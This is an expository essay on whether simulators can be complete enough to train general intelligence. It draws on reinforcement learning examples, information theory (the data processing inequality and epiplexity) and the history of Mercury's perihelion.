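# Can a Simulated Environment Be Complete Enough to Train General Intelligence?

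## What a simulator contains and what "complete" could mean

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often train an agent, a program that chooses actions, inside a simulator, a program that stands in for the world and computes the result of each action. Game-playing programs, walking robots and language models that operate office software have all been trained this way. Whether such training could produce general intelligence is disputed. Sceptics argue that a simulator contains only what its builders know, so an agent trained only there cannot learn more about the world than they know. Their opponents reply that a rich enough simulation could approximate the physical world, or could at least teach an ability to learn that works outside the simulation. Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what a simulator must contain to be complete.

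### Reinforcement learning on a frozen lake

Agents in simulators mostly learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. The Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a toy program for beginners, has all the parts this requires. The agent has to cross a four-by-four grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and four of the squares in between are holes.

The agent's current square is the *state*, so there are sixteen states. The *actions* are left, down, right and up. A *transition rule* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. Because the ice is slippery, the agent moves in the chosen direction or slides to one side or the other, each with probability 1/3. Reaching the goal earns a *reward* of 1 and everything else earns 0. An attempt ends at the goal, in a hole, or after 100 moves.

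A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning means adjusting the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is at most 1 and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With γ set to 1, a policy's score on the lake is its chance of reaching the goal in time. The agent starts without the map or the slip probabilities. It receives the number of its square, picks a move, and receives a new number and a reward. In larger problems it receives an *observation*, such as a camera image, that reveals only part of the state.

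Good policies here can look odd. The third square of the second row has holes to its left and right and safe ice above and below. An agent that heads down, toward the goal, falls in with probability 2/3, because both sideways slips end in a hole. Heading straight for the left-hand hole lowers that probability to 1/3, because both slips then land on safe ice. Nobody programmed this strategy, but it follows from the rules, and a learner can find it by trial and error.

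This kind of trial and error takes a great many trials, which is the main reason for doing it in a simulator. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, note that simulators running in parallel can supply billions of samples within a few hours. Gathering the same experience in the real world would be very expensive for most tasks and impossible for some, and a half-trained robot can hurt somebody. Nan Jiang, in a July 2025 blog post, *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, adds that researchers need the speed as much as the agents do. Getting an algorithm to work on a new problem takes many attempts even in a fast simulator, and in a clinical trial a single round of data collection easily takes months. A drawback of simulators is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what happens in a simulator and what happens in the world it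 represents.

### Written, learned and formal simulators

Traditional simulators are written by hand. A physics engine computes how bodies move and collide, and an emulator of an old game console runs rules that a programmer wrote decades ago. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) name two advantages of such programs for training: guarantees about physics, such as the conservation of momentum, and runs that anyone can repeat exactly from the same inputs.

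Hand-written simulators for language models copy software more often than physics. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe clones of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal. Each clone comes with tasks and a grader, which automatically checks the outcome and turns it into a reward. Even software is expensive to copy faithfully. They report that a replica of a website costs around $20,000, and that a high-quality replica of a complex product like Slack, the workplace messaging service, can cost around $300,000.

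A learned world model is a neural network trained on recorded data, often video, to predict what follows an action. Mint traces the concept to a 1943 book by the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds no consensus on what such a model should predict, and sorts the systems by function into renderers, simulators and planners. Only the simulating use matters for training. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes robots improving through imagined sequences of events instead of repeated physical attempts.

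Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* is a current example. It turns a written prompt into a scene that a user can move through and alter. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, the company unveiled it on 27 October 2026, and it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes. Worlds of this kind can look convincing. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, people told the real video game *Doom* from a generated version only 58 to 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. But the network reproduces patterns in its training data and solves no equations of motion, so nothing in it enforces the physics. It is also hard to inspect. Of 163 systems that Wang and colleagues audited, only six let a user query the state of objects or the physical parameters while the simulation runs. But because a learned model is trained on recordings rather than given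 rules, it may pick up regularities that its makers never noticed.

Formal systems are another class. In a proof checker, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step, the state is the list of statements still to prove and an action is a proposed step. The rules of logic determine the next state, and the reward comes when the list is empty. A valid step in the checker is a valid step in the mathematics, whereas a physics engine only imitates real physics and may do so badly. The proof checker is also a verifier, a procedure that decides whether an answer is correct. The grader attached to the Excel clone is a verifier too, but it is more likely to make mistakes.

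### Static and expanding simulators

Frozen Lake's settings can be adjusted to make infinitely many versions of the game. Fourteen of its squares can each be ice or a hole, which gives 16,384 possible maps, some of them impassable, and the slip probability can take any value from 0 to 1. For Jiang and colleagues, it is still a *static simulator*, because the set of things that can vary stays the same throughout training. They also put NetHack, a complex game that generates a new dungeon for every attempt, in this class. A static simulator can include a vast range of tasks, but it offers only experiences from the domain its designers had in mind.

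An *expanding simulator* gains new states, actions or rules during training. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the need for one with a virtual assistant that shops, books and searches on the web. If the assistant trains on a frozen copy of the web, it never encounters page designs and products that appear later. Engineers can code in whatever they find missing, or retrain a learned world model on records of the assistant's real use. Both methods give the training *grounding*, which means that data or feedback from outside the learner and its simulator tie it to the world. A simulator could also expand without grounding, if a program kept generating new environments for an agent without any outside data or feedback.

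Whether a simulator is static or expanding depends partly on how one defines an environment. Jiang and colleagues point out in a footnote that one can number every possible environment and treat the whole collection as a single universal environment, which by definition never grows. The distinction still matters in practice because what an agent learns depends on which environments it encounters.

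### Three things a simulator can lack

Suppose an engineer wants Frozen Lake to represent a real lake in winter. Real ice weakens when people cross it repeatedly. No setting of the program produces that effect, so no amount of play will reveal it. The weakening is a *missing law*, a regularity of the world that the simulator's rules neither state nor imply. A simulator can contain a law that nobody wrote into it. For example, a simulator of colliding gas molecules needs no code about pressure, because the relation between pressure and temperature emerges from the collisions.

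Even with a perfect theory of ice, the engineer would not know where the holes were on that lake that morning. This is a *missing particular fact*, a detail that no general law implies, so somebody has to go and look. Genomes and street plans are other examples. Google DeepMind lists Genie 4's inability to simulate real-world locations with perfect accuracy as a limitation. Mint gives the example of a broken freezer at the back of a shop, which makes the fish rot and which no camera records.

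An *uncomputed consequence* is something that the rules already imply but nobody has yet derived. The advice to walk straight at the hole was one until somebody worked it out. Deriving it takes a minute with a pencil, but other consequences are as hard to derive as anything in mathematics, where a few axioms imply theorems that take centuries to prove. Computation alone can supply a consequence, but finding a missing law requires observations that can contradict the rules already in the program.

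*Experiments versus models* (Morgan, 2005) draws a similar distinction between economists' mathematical models and their laboratory experiments. A model can surprise the economist who built it, but in principle the economist can trace any result back to what went into the model. An experiment can also confound economists by producing a pattern that existing theory cannot explain. Morgan's example is preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down. Economists could discover this only because their subjects were free to behave in ways that no theory dictated.

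Parke rejects the generalisation, arguing that neither surprise nor strength of inference always separates experiments from simulations, and that the advantage depends on context. Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, makes a narrower point that is harder to dispute. A simulation incorporates evidence that somebody collected earlier, so a person who lacks that evidence can gain new knowledge of the world by running it. Whether a result is new therefore depends on what that person already knows. A weather model may teach a forecaster something true about tomorrow, although other people already had the physics and the measurements behind it. Morgan's contrast holds best for a hand-written model whose rules are all explicit, and is less secure for a learned world model, whose builders may be unable to list what went into it.

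### Three standards of completeness

The most demanding standard is an exact copy of the world, with every law and every particular fact. Nobody attempts this for the whole world, but on a small scale engineers build what Nan Jiang calls a "digital twin", a near one-to-one replica in which a policy can be trained and then deployed directly in the real system. Even a digital twin can be too difficult to build. When Jiang proposed a simulator for a wireless network, a collaborator who had a digital twin in mind objected that modelling how the beams reflect would be a massive research project in itself. Training also needs a reward, and somebody would still have to decide which outcomes earn one, because an exact copy of the world contains only states and transitions.

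A looser requirement is that a simulator cover every task of interest. A simulator for training accountants can then leave out the weather on Jupiter. Covering every task is still difficult, because Jiang and colleagues take the relevant tasks to be those that humans engage in, would engage in or would benefit from, and that list changes as the world does. A rich environment can also lack the relevant tasks. They observe that no one would choose an agent to drive a car just because it could do anything in the open-ended game Minecraft.

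The most permissive standard is adequacy for teaching skills that transfer outside the simulator. A simulator can be wrong about a great deal and still meet this standard, as long as an agent trained in it can cope with what it finds outside, by learning quickly if necessary. Nan Jiang describes a related but less demanding idea, the "vibe simulator", which captures only the essential dynamics of a system. Engineers use it to debug their training method, then discard the trained policy and train again on real data. Because the engineers keep only what they learned about the method, a vibe simulator doesn't have to teach the agent transferable skills, as the adequacy standard requires.

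The standards differ in which gaps they allow. An exact copy omits no laws or facts. Full coverage allows a simulator to omit those that make no difference to any task on the list. Adequacy also allows it to omit some that do make a difference, provided the agent can learn them after it leaves the simulator. An argument that an exact copy is impossible may therefore not rule out adequacy, and evidence that skills transfer from crude simulators doesn't show that anyone could build an exact copy.

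### General ability and discovery

"General intelligence" also needs a careful definition. One well-known formal measure adds up an agent's expected performance in every computable environment, giving simpler environments more weight, but no computer can evaluate it. Jiang and colleagues instead define when one model is more general than another. Given a set of tasks and a threshold of acceptable performance on each, model A is more general than model B if A exceeds the threshold on more tasks than B does and at least matches B on every task where B meets it.

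The second condition is strict. If model B passes four out of ten tasks, and model A passes those four and two more but scores slightly lower than B on one of the original four, neither model is more general than the other. There may also be no most general model. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The definition does provide a way to say that a system is becoming more general over time, which is how Jiang and colleagues think of general intelligence, as continual improvement rather than a final state.

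What counts as complete depends on the task set. The task set also affects how easily two questions are confused: whether training in simulation can produce general ability, meaning competence across a wide range of the things people do, and whether a learner that never leaves the simulation can discover new facts about the world. If the tasks include original research in physics or biology, general ability requires discovery, so doubt that the learner can make discoveries looks like doubt that simulation can train general intelligence at all. But a system could have either ability without the other. It could do the work of an accountant, a programmer and a translator without adding anything to human knowledge, as most competent people do. A program confined to a proof checker might be unable to do everyday tasks such as booking a taxi, yet still settle a famous conjecture by working out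 a consequence of the axioms that nobody had computed.

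## The argument that a learner cannot outrun its simulator

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues argued that static simulators hold agents back. They were criticising their own field, which had put much more effort into improving models and training methods than into deciding what data an agent should learn from. Reinforcement learning does study *exploration*, the deliberate search for unfamiliar experience, but only inside a simulator, so they concluded that learning there must eventually level off. Sceptics of simulation often want to conclude further that an agent cannot overtake the people who built its simulator, but this requires another premise, which is usually false.

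### From a fixed range to a plateau

The argument starts from the fact that a simulator's rules determine what an agent can experience in it. A *trajectory* τ is the full record of one attempt: s₀, a₀, r₁, s₁, a₁, r₂ and so on, where s is a state, a is an action and r is a reward. Given a policy π and a starting state s₀, the rules assign every trajectory a probability, P(τ | π, s₀). The simulator's range is the set of trajectories with a probability above zero for some policy and starting state. Even Frozen Lake, with four actions, at most three outcomes for each and a limit of 100 moves, could have as many as 12¹⁰⁰ different attempts, or about 10¹⁰⁸, but the ice never wears thin in any of them because the rules don't allow it.

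Exploration moves an agent around within this range. An agent that only repeats what has worked so far can get stuck with a mediocre policy, so researchers make it act at random occasionally or give it extra reward for reaching states it has seldom visited. Either method changes π, and therefore which trajectories occur and how often, but not the transition rule or the set of possible trajectories. Jiang and colleagues compare this with choosing which examples to draw from a fixed dataset, which can speed up learning but adds nothing to the dataset.

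An agent learns nothing more from a situation it already handles perfectly, and very little from one far beyond its abilities. Frozen Lake soon runs out of useful situations. The agent chooses a move on only eleven of the sixteen squares, since the other five are the holes and the goal. If it always makes the same move on the same square, it has 4¹¹ possible policies, about 4.2 million. Once it has found the best of them, further practice cannot raise its score. A simulator with adjustable settings provides useful situations for longer, and Jiang and colleagues agree that training across many settings can make agents more robust. They expect learning to plateau there too, because the settings only vary a domain that the designers chose in advance.

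Their virtual assistant, trained on a frozen copy of the web, shows why the plateau matters. Rewarding the assistant for visiting pages it has seldom seen may lead it to a cheaper shop or a cancellation form three menus down, but never to a checkout page added after the copy was made. Once it stops learning, the assistant gradually falls behind the real web.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, because they follow from the definition of a static simulator. The argument is weakest in assuming that practice inside the simulator's range does little for performance outside it. An assistant that has filled in ten thousand forms may well cope with an unfamiliar one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that large models trained on fixed collections of text can be impressively general. They were more pessimistic about reinforcement learning, because nobody had yet shown that performance on new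 tasks improves predictably with the amount of simulated training. That was a fair observation in 2022, but it is weak evidence about what later systems can do.

Whether an agent in a static simulator eventually stops improving depends on the simulator. Frozen Lake has a best policy, and an agent can find it quickly. A proof checker also has fixed rules, but there is no last theorem, so an agent could keep learning mathematics there indefinitely, though it wouldn't learn anything else. The claim that learning plateaus is most secure if it means that the agent stops acquiring new kinds of ability, though it may keep improving at the kinds it has.

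Letting the assistant out onto the live web does not guarantee that it will keep learning. Jiang and colleagues imagine that it finds good deals on Amazon, so it visits Amazon more often and collects more Amazon pages. Its engineers use those pages to refine the simulator, and the assistant gets even better at Amazon. In the end it never looks at any other shop, including those with better prices. They describe such a dead end with an equation:

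θ* = arg min_θ E_{Z∼D(θ*)}[L(Z, θ)]

Here θ is the model's adjustable numbers, D(θ*) is the data the model gathers when those numbers are θ*, and L is its error on a piece of data Z. The equation holds when θ* is already the best fit to the data that the model's own behaviour gathers. Retraining on that data then changes nothing, however large the world outside is. To improve further, the assistant or its engineers have to look for data on which it does badly.

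### What the builders do not know

None of this implies that an agent cannot overtake its builders. That would follow only if the builders already knew everything in the simulator's range. The people who write a simulator know its rules, but they rarely know all the consequences of those rules.

Board games are the standard counterexample. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, credit it with fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play both games. The programmers knew the rules, which fit on a page, but had not worked out the strategies that followed from them. AlphaZero surpassed its builders by finding those strategies, while staying within the games they had specified.

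The extra premise can fail in other ways. The makers of a learned world model may not know every regularity in their recordings, and a large simulator usually has many builders. If one specialist supplies the equations for air flow and another supplies those for tyres, an agent that masters the whole simulator may know more than either specialist.

A weaker claim survives these objections. A learner that stays in a simulator cannot get evidence for a law or particular fact that the simulator leaves out. It might still guess the law by chance, since a program that writes random equations will eventually write the right one. But the right equation would look wrong inside the simulator, because it would predict events that never happen there. An agent on Frozen Lake that suspected that the ice was weakening would test the idea, find the ice as strong as ever and drop it.

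### Human data as an echo chamber

Silver and Sutton make a similar argument against systems that learn mainly by imitating people, as large language models do. Such a system can learn the mistakes in its data along with the knowledge. They suggest that an agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles in light of the results. Without such contact with the world, they argue, even a sophisticated agent would become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

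Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to rewards. If an expert scores an agent's cake recipe by reading it, the agent can never do better than recipes the expert already appreciates. If somebody bakes the cake and reports how it tastes, a recipe that looks absurd on paper can still score well. They call this second kind of reward grounded, because it measures the consequences of an action instead of an expert's prior opinion of it.

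Their use of "grounded" is looser than the definition given earlier, which requires data or feedback from outside both the learner and its simulator. One of their examples is an agent that searches for a stronger material and takes its reward from a materials simulator, which computes quantities such as tensile strength. The reward is grounded in their sense because no human judges the material in advance. But the simulator still relies on experts' theories of how materials behave. If it leaves out some way in which real materials crack, the agent will be rewarded for materials that are strong only in simulation, and nothing in its training will correct the error until somebody makes a sample and tests its strength.

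Silver and Sutton criticise simulation more for its narrowness than for missing laws. Earlier agents mastered backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft in simulators, but Silver and Sutton regard these as closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, and say the agents never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world. Training on human text then produced systems that could attempt almost anything. They write that the field lost agents' ability to discover knowledge for themselves in this change, and give AlphaZero as an example of that ability. So they credit simulation with discovery and fault it for narrowness, which is almost the reverse of the usual sceptic's complaint. Discovery here means working out what the rules of a game imply, but they hold that agents need observations of the world to find new principles in physics.

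### A simulator built by flat-Earthers

Silver returned to the subject in an interview that WIRED published on 27 April 2026, this time using the example of a flat Earth. The blogger rustj, in *The Shape of the Ask*, summarises Silver as saying there that the next major advance will come from systems that learn through action, trial and error, and simulated experience, because dependence on human data fundamentally limits language models. If everyone in a society believes that the Earth is flat, for example, a language model trained on that society's writings will repeat the belief, and further training on the same writings will only make the model repeat it more fluently.

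The second half of the position is harder to reconcile with the example. Suppose the same society builds a simulator and puts an agent in it to learn by experience. The agent sails out to sea and looks back at the harbour. On the real Earth, the harbour would disappear below the horizon from the bottom up. In the simulator it only shrinks, because the programmers made the sea flat. An agent that hypothesised a round Earth would make worse predictions than one that assumed a flat Earth, and would get less reward if its tasks involved navigation. The agent would learn through action and trial and error, and still end up with its builders' mistake.

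The simulator is worse than the library in one respect. Flat-Earthers who go to sea may record that the hulls of distant ships disappear before their masts, even if they can't explain it. A language model trained on their logbooks would have the anomaly in its data. Programmers who built a simulator from the accepted flat-Earth theory would leave it out. A learned world model trained on video of the harbour might keep it, which is a reason not to treat all simulators alike.

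The simulator could expose a false belief held by its builders if that belief contradicts what the programmed rules imply. Suppose the builders believe in a flat Earth but have also discovered, and programmed, the law that all matter attracts all other matter. If their simulator lets rock flow under great pressure, as real rock does over long periods, a disc the size of a planet will collapse into a ball. Running the program exposes a conflict between their beliefs that they had missed because nobody had done the calculation. It can't overturn a false belief that the builders wrote into the rules themselves.

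Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, reports that Sutton makes a parallel argument, that a language model trained on data from 1900 could not have come up with relativity. Patel disagrees with part of Sutton's wider case, and thinks the concepts Sutton uses to separate language models from true intelligence are not mutually exclusive. Relativity is a less clear-cut example than the flat Earth, because by 1900 physicists had already published some of the evidence, including Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism and Michelson and Morley's attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. A simulator that contained only Newton's mechanics would have included neither the equations nor the experimental results.

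### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that plans to train agents in simulations on a very large scale. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round in European history. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, Silver wants a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge." The chipmaker NVIDIA is designing training infrastructure with the company. In an NVIDIA announcement, Silver says that building systems that know what humans already know is the easier problem of AI, and that building systems that discover new knowledge is harder. NVIDIA describes the goal as models that learn "through simulation and experience".

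The fullest description of the method comes from Huang and Lin, partners at Sequoia, the venture firm that co-led the funding round. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, they write that the agent will have no pre-training and no human data, and will learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". They hope for a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. Investors have every reason to describe such a plan at its most ambitious, but the wording raises the flat-Earth problem directly. If the people who build that world write its physics by hand, the agent can recover the laws they wrote and perhaps work out consequences they missed, but it cannot find a law they left out.

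A ban on human data also does not keep human knowledge out. A physics engine contains Newton's laws even if the agent never reads about Newton. Zhan, another investor, makes a harsher version of this point about start-ups that sell training environments to AI companies. The abstract of Zhan's 2026 talk, *The RL Environment Land Grab*, describes the start-ups' product as human feedback in a simulator, with human limitations included, and argues that the durable signal comes from the world itself. Zhan favors, for example, companies that take their training rewards from laboratory experiments or from robots at work.

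Silver's plan is consistent with the echo-chamber argument if "simulation" means something that the agent builds and corrects for itself. The Decoder describes learned world models, internal to the agent, as the core of his vision. Sutton's business partner Khurram Javed makes a similar argument in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sequoia Capital's interview with both of them. Javed says that a simulator written by people improves only when people notice an error in it, whereas an agent that learns its own model from experience can fix the errors itself. He therefore wants agents to learn from simulators they make themselves. Sutton's view of simulators written by people is that any simulation of the world is "microscopic". But an agent can find the errors in its own model only if some of its experience comes from the world, and the accounts by Ineffable's partners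 and investors do not specify how much of it will.

### Learning ability and knowledge

The main reply to the sceptics is that a simulator does lack laws and facts, but that this doesn't matter much for general intelligence, because the simulator only has to train the ability to learn. The learner can pick up knowledge of the world later, from the world itself.

To illustrate the distinction, suppose a simulator generates thousands of slot machines, each with two levers that pay out with different, randomly chosen probabilities, and gives an agent a hundred pulls on each machine. Always choosing the left or the right lever earns no more on average than choosing at random. A better strategy is to pull each lever ten times and then stay with the one that has paid out more often. If the agent then uses this strategy on a real machine whose levers pay out with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it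 will identify the better lever more than 99 per cent of the time. Which lever is better on that machine is a particular fact missing from the simulator, but the agent can still learn it. Training has produced a procedure L that turns data D into knowledge L(D), and the simulator limits D only while the agent is inside it.

A more ambitious version of the reply draws on human evolution. Our ancestors had to find food, avoid predators and get along with one another. Understanding electrons did not help them have more children, yet their descendants discovered quantum mechanics. EQT Ventures, one of Ineffable's investors, makes a similar point about mathematics: evolution had no intelligence to imitate and only survival as feedback, yet it produced minds that can discover mathematics on roughly twenty watts. The brain did not have to change for these discoveries to happen. Sutton calls the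 people of past centuries "fundamentally the same machine", and Alfred Lin, one of the interviewers, adds that the store of knowledge has grown since then. If such narrow pressures can produce a general ability to learn, perhaps a simulator without quantum mechanics could train an agent that would one day discover it in a laboratory.

Anyone who argues this way gives up the claim that a learner can discover new laws without leaving its simulator. Physicists came to quantum mechanics because measurements, such as the spectrum of light from hot objects, contradicted the theories they had. An agent would also need such measurements, and could get them only as fast as real experiments produce them. Someone making this reply therefore agrees with Silver and Sutton on this point, and defends only the idea that simulation can train general ability, by the standard of adequacy.

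The agent must also still be able to learn when it arrives. Sutton complains that the weights of today's language models, the adjustable numbers set in training, never change while people use them. Javed adds that updating a whole model on one new example damages what it already knew, which Sutton thinks better algorithms could fix. The slot-machine agent doesn't need such updates, because it can learn by keeping a tally of wins in its memory. Silver and Sutton also count adaptation within a model's working context as learning. It is much less clear that memory alone could take an agent as far as a new physics. The assistant that never looked beyond Amazon shows that an agent can stop learning even when the whole world is available to it.

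A more serious weakness of the comparison with human evolution is that our ancestors evolved in the real world, not in a simulator. Quantum mechanics governed the chemistry of every leaf and every eye, even if nobody had to understand it. Their history shows that a narrow reward in a complete world can produce a general learner, but not that an incomplete world would do as well. Squirrels evolved in the same world and, as Sonya Huang remarks in the interview with Sutton and Javed, they cannot prove theorems. Evolution produced animals that can prove theorems in one line of descent among millions. Nobody knows which features of that line's history were essential, so nobody can say whether a given simulator includes them.

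The builders' assumptions can also shape the agent's learning strategy. Every slot machine in the simulator had fixed odds, so the agent learned to stop testing after twenty pulls. On a real machine whose odds drift, it will settle on one lever and keep pulling it long after the other has become better. Adding drifting machines to the training could help, but someone first has to think of drift. Jiang and colleagues propose automating part of that work with a search for new environments, which people would keep close to tasks that matter in the world.

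## What can be learned by running known rules

The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, is an exact version of the claim that a simulator offers no evidence for a missing law. It limits what anyone can learn about the world by running a program, but not what they can learn about the program's own consequences. A learner with limited computing power can learn a great deal about those consequences, and in 2026 a group of researchers proposed a way to measure how much.

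### The data processing inequality

Let L stand for a law of nature that nobody is yet sure of, K for everything the builders know, including any measurements they hold, S for the simulator they write, and T for the trajectories it produces. The builders learn about L from the world, write S from K and run S to get T:

L → K → S → T

Uncertainty about L is its entropy, H(L), in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The *mutual information* between the law and the trajectories,

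I(L;T) = H(L) − H(L | T),

is the average amount by which seeing the trajectories reduces the uncertainty about the law. By the data processing inequality, information about L can only stay the same or shrink along the chain:

I(L;T) ≤ I(L;S) ≤ I(L;K)

The proof is short. One can split the information that K and T jointly give about L in two ways, which must have the same total:

I(L;K) + I(L;T | K) = I(L;T) + I(L;K | T)

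Someone who already has K learns nothing more about L from T, because the program computed T without taking any more data from the world, so I(L;T | K) is zero. Since I(L;K | T) cannot be negative, I(L;T) is at most I(L;K).

Suppose the real law is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, which is two bits of uncertainty. The builders' experiments have ruled out C and D but cannot separate A from B, so the builders have one bit of information. They have to program one of the two, so they toss a coin and choose A. An agent that trains in the simulator may identify A perfectly, but this shows only that the real law is either A or B, with even odds. If the agent doesn't know about the coin toss, it may become certain that A is the real law, and half the time it will be wrong.

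The limit does not rise with more training, a better learning algorithm or a cleverer choice of actions. It rises only if grounding connects L to the learner through something else, such as a camera or a laboratory result.

For a learned world model, K includes the recordings and any regularities in them that the builders overlooked. A person who starts without K can still learn about L from the simulator, but nobody can learn more about L from it than K contained.

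In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) apply the inequality to data augmentation, which makes extra training examples by transforming existing ones. Rotating the image of a galaxy is legitimate because the laws of physics don't depend on the galaxy's orientation. But the rotated image contains only the original observation plus that assumption. Training on the output of a wrong generative model amplifies that model's mistakes. They also warn that a method that enforces a symmetry perfectly cannot discover new physics that violates it. The same limit applies to a simulator with the symmetry in its code.

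### Mercury's perihelion

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its *perihelion*, the point nearest the Sun, advances by about 574 arcseconds per century relative to the distant stars. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 arcseconds of this advance, leaving 42. Later tracking of a spacecraft orbiting Mercury put the total slightly above 575, which leaves 43.

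If a nineteenth-century astronomer had simulated the Sun and planets on a computer using Newton's law, Mercury's perihelion would have advanced by 532 arcseconds per century in the simulation, however long it ran. An agent trained there to predict Mercury's position would have learned to expect 532. The other 43 arcseconds of the real advance would not have appeared in the trajectories even as a faint irregularity, so a more intelligent agent would have had nothing more to notice.

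Astronomers discovered that Mercury's orbit departs from Newtonian predictions because they could compare their calculations with a record of observations. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier compared a Newtonian calculation, done by hand, with timings of Mercury's passages across the face of the Sun that went back to 1697. He found an advance in the planet's perihelion, its closest point to the Sun, that he could not account for. The calculation was as necessary as the telescopes, because the observed advance of 574 arcseconds per century is anomalous only in comparison with the predicted 532. Physicists still work this way. Grosso and colleagues describe a discovery in fundamental physics as a statistically significant deviation from what the best current models predict, and physicists use simulations to produce those predictions.

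The comparison shows that something is missing, but not what kind of thing. Le Verrier had earlier explained a discrepancy in the orbit of Uranus by assuming an unknown planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to the place he had calculated. In that case a particular fact was missing and Newton's law survived. He proposed an unseen planet near Mercury too, but nobody ever found it. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, adds an advance on each orbit of

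6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

radians. Here G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a half the length of the ellipse and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds, so what the Newtonian calculation lacked was a law.

### Short programs with rich output

Physicists use enormous amounts of computing to simulate rules they already know. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, produces 40 million proton collisions per second, and physicists simulate collisions to predict what its detectors should record. According to Grosso and colleagues, one full simulation takes 1 to 10 seconds, and a comprehensive analysis may need between a billion and ten billion of them. On a single processor, that would take roughly 30 to 3,000 years.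 By the data processing inequality, the output on its own contains no information about an unknown law beyond what the physicists started with. They run the simulations because nobody can get the predictions just by looking at the equations.

Kolmogorov complexity, another classical measure of information, gives no more credit for this work. The Kolmogorov complexity C(x) of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million digits of π look patternless, but a program of a few lines can print them, so their complexity is low. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. If a program f transforms x into something else, then

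C(f(x)) ≤ C(x) + C(f) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on x. For a simulator, x is the starting state together with any random seed, f is the set of rules and f(x) is the record of everything that happens. However many storms or chess games that record contains, its complexity barely exceeds that of the rules and the starting state, plus a few digits for how long to run the program.

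Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that such measures miss something important about learning. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the algorithm that trained AlphaZero is also short. Yet the resulting network has tens of millions of adjustable numbers and plays better than any human. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the network contains little more information than the rules, the algorithm and a random seed. The same is true in Go and theorem proving. Shannon's entropy and Kolmogorov's complexity both ignore how much computation it takes to get from a rule to its consequences, so they treat the two as almost the same thing, even though they are very different for anyone who has to do the computing.

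### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers with a limited computing budget. They call it *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity. It starts from the idea of describing data in two parts, a model of the data and then whatever the model fails to predict. Suppose that X is a random dataset and that a program P assigns it the probability P(X). Writing down the program takes |P| bits, and encoding the data with its help takes log₂ 1/P(X) bits. Among all programs that run within a time budget B, let P* be the one with the smallest expected total:

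P* = arg min_P { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

The epiplexity of X is |P*|, the length of this best program. The other term, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to an observer with that budget. The sequence 01 repeated endlessly has little of either. Coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no model of them beats guessing. High epiplexity requires data that a learner can keep predicting better by building larger models.

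A pseudorandom generator shows how computation can create information in this sense. It stretches a short seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has 1,000 bits and the output a million, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 1,000 bits, since an observer with unlimited time could try every seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer restricted to efficient computation, the time-bounded entropy is close to the full length of the output. The epiplexity stays close to zero, so the generator creates randomness but nothing to learn. Their theorem about structure is much weaker. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, it guarantees only that some datasets exist whose epiplexity grows with the logarithm of their size. The case that computation creates useful amounts of structure therefore depends on experiments.

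Searching all possible programs is out of the question, so the experiments use neural networks and estimate epiplexity from their training. If P_i is the network just before it sees the i-th piece of data, Z_i, and P_M is the network at the end, the estimate is

Σ_i ( log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_M(Z_i) ).

This is the area between the curve of prediction errors during training and their final level. The area is small for trivial data, where the errors drop at once, and for noise, where they never drop. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is not rigorous. They also use a slower method that trains a student network on the output of a teacher. The slower method typically gives values several times lower, but ranks datasets in much the same order.

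### What networks learn from very simple rules

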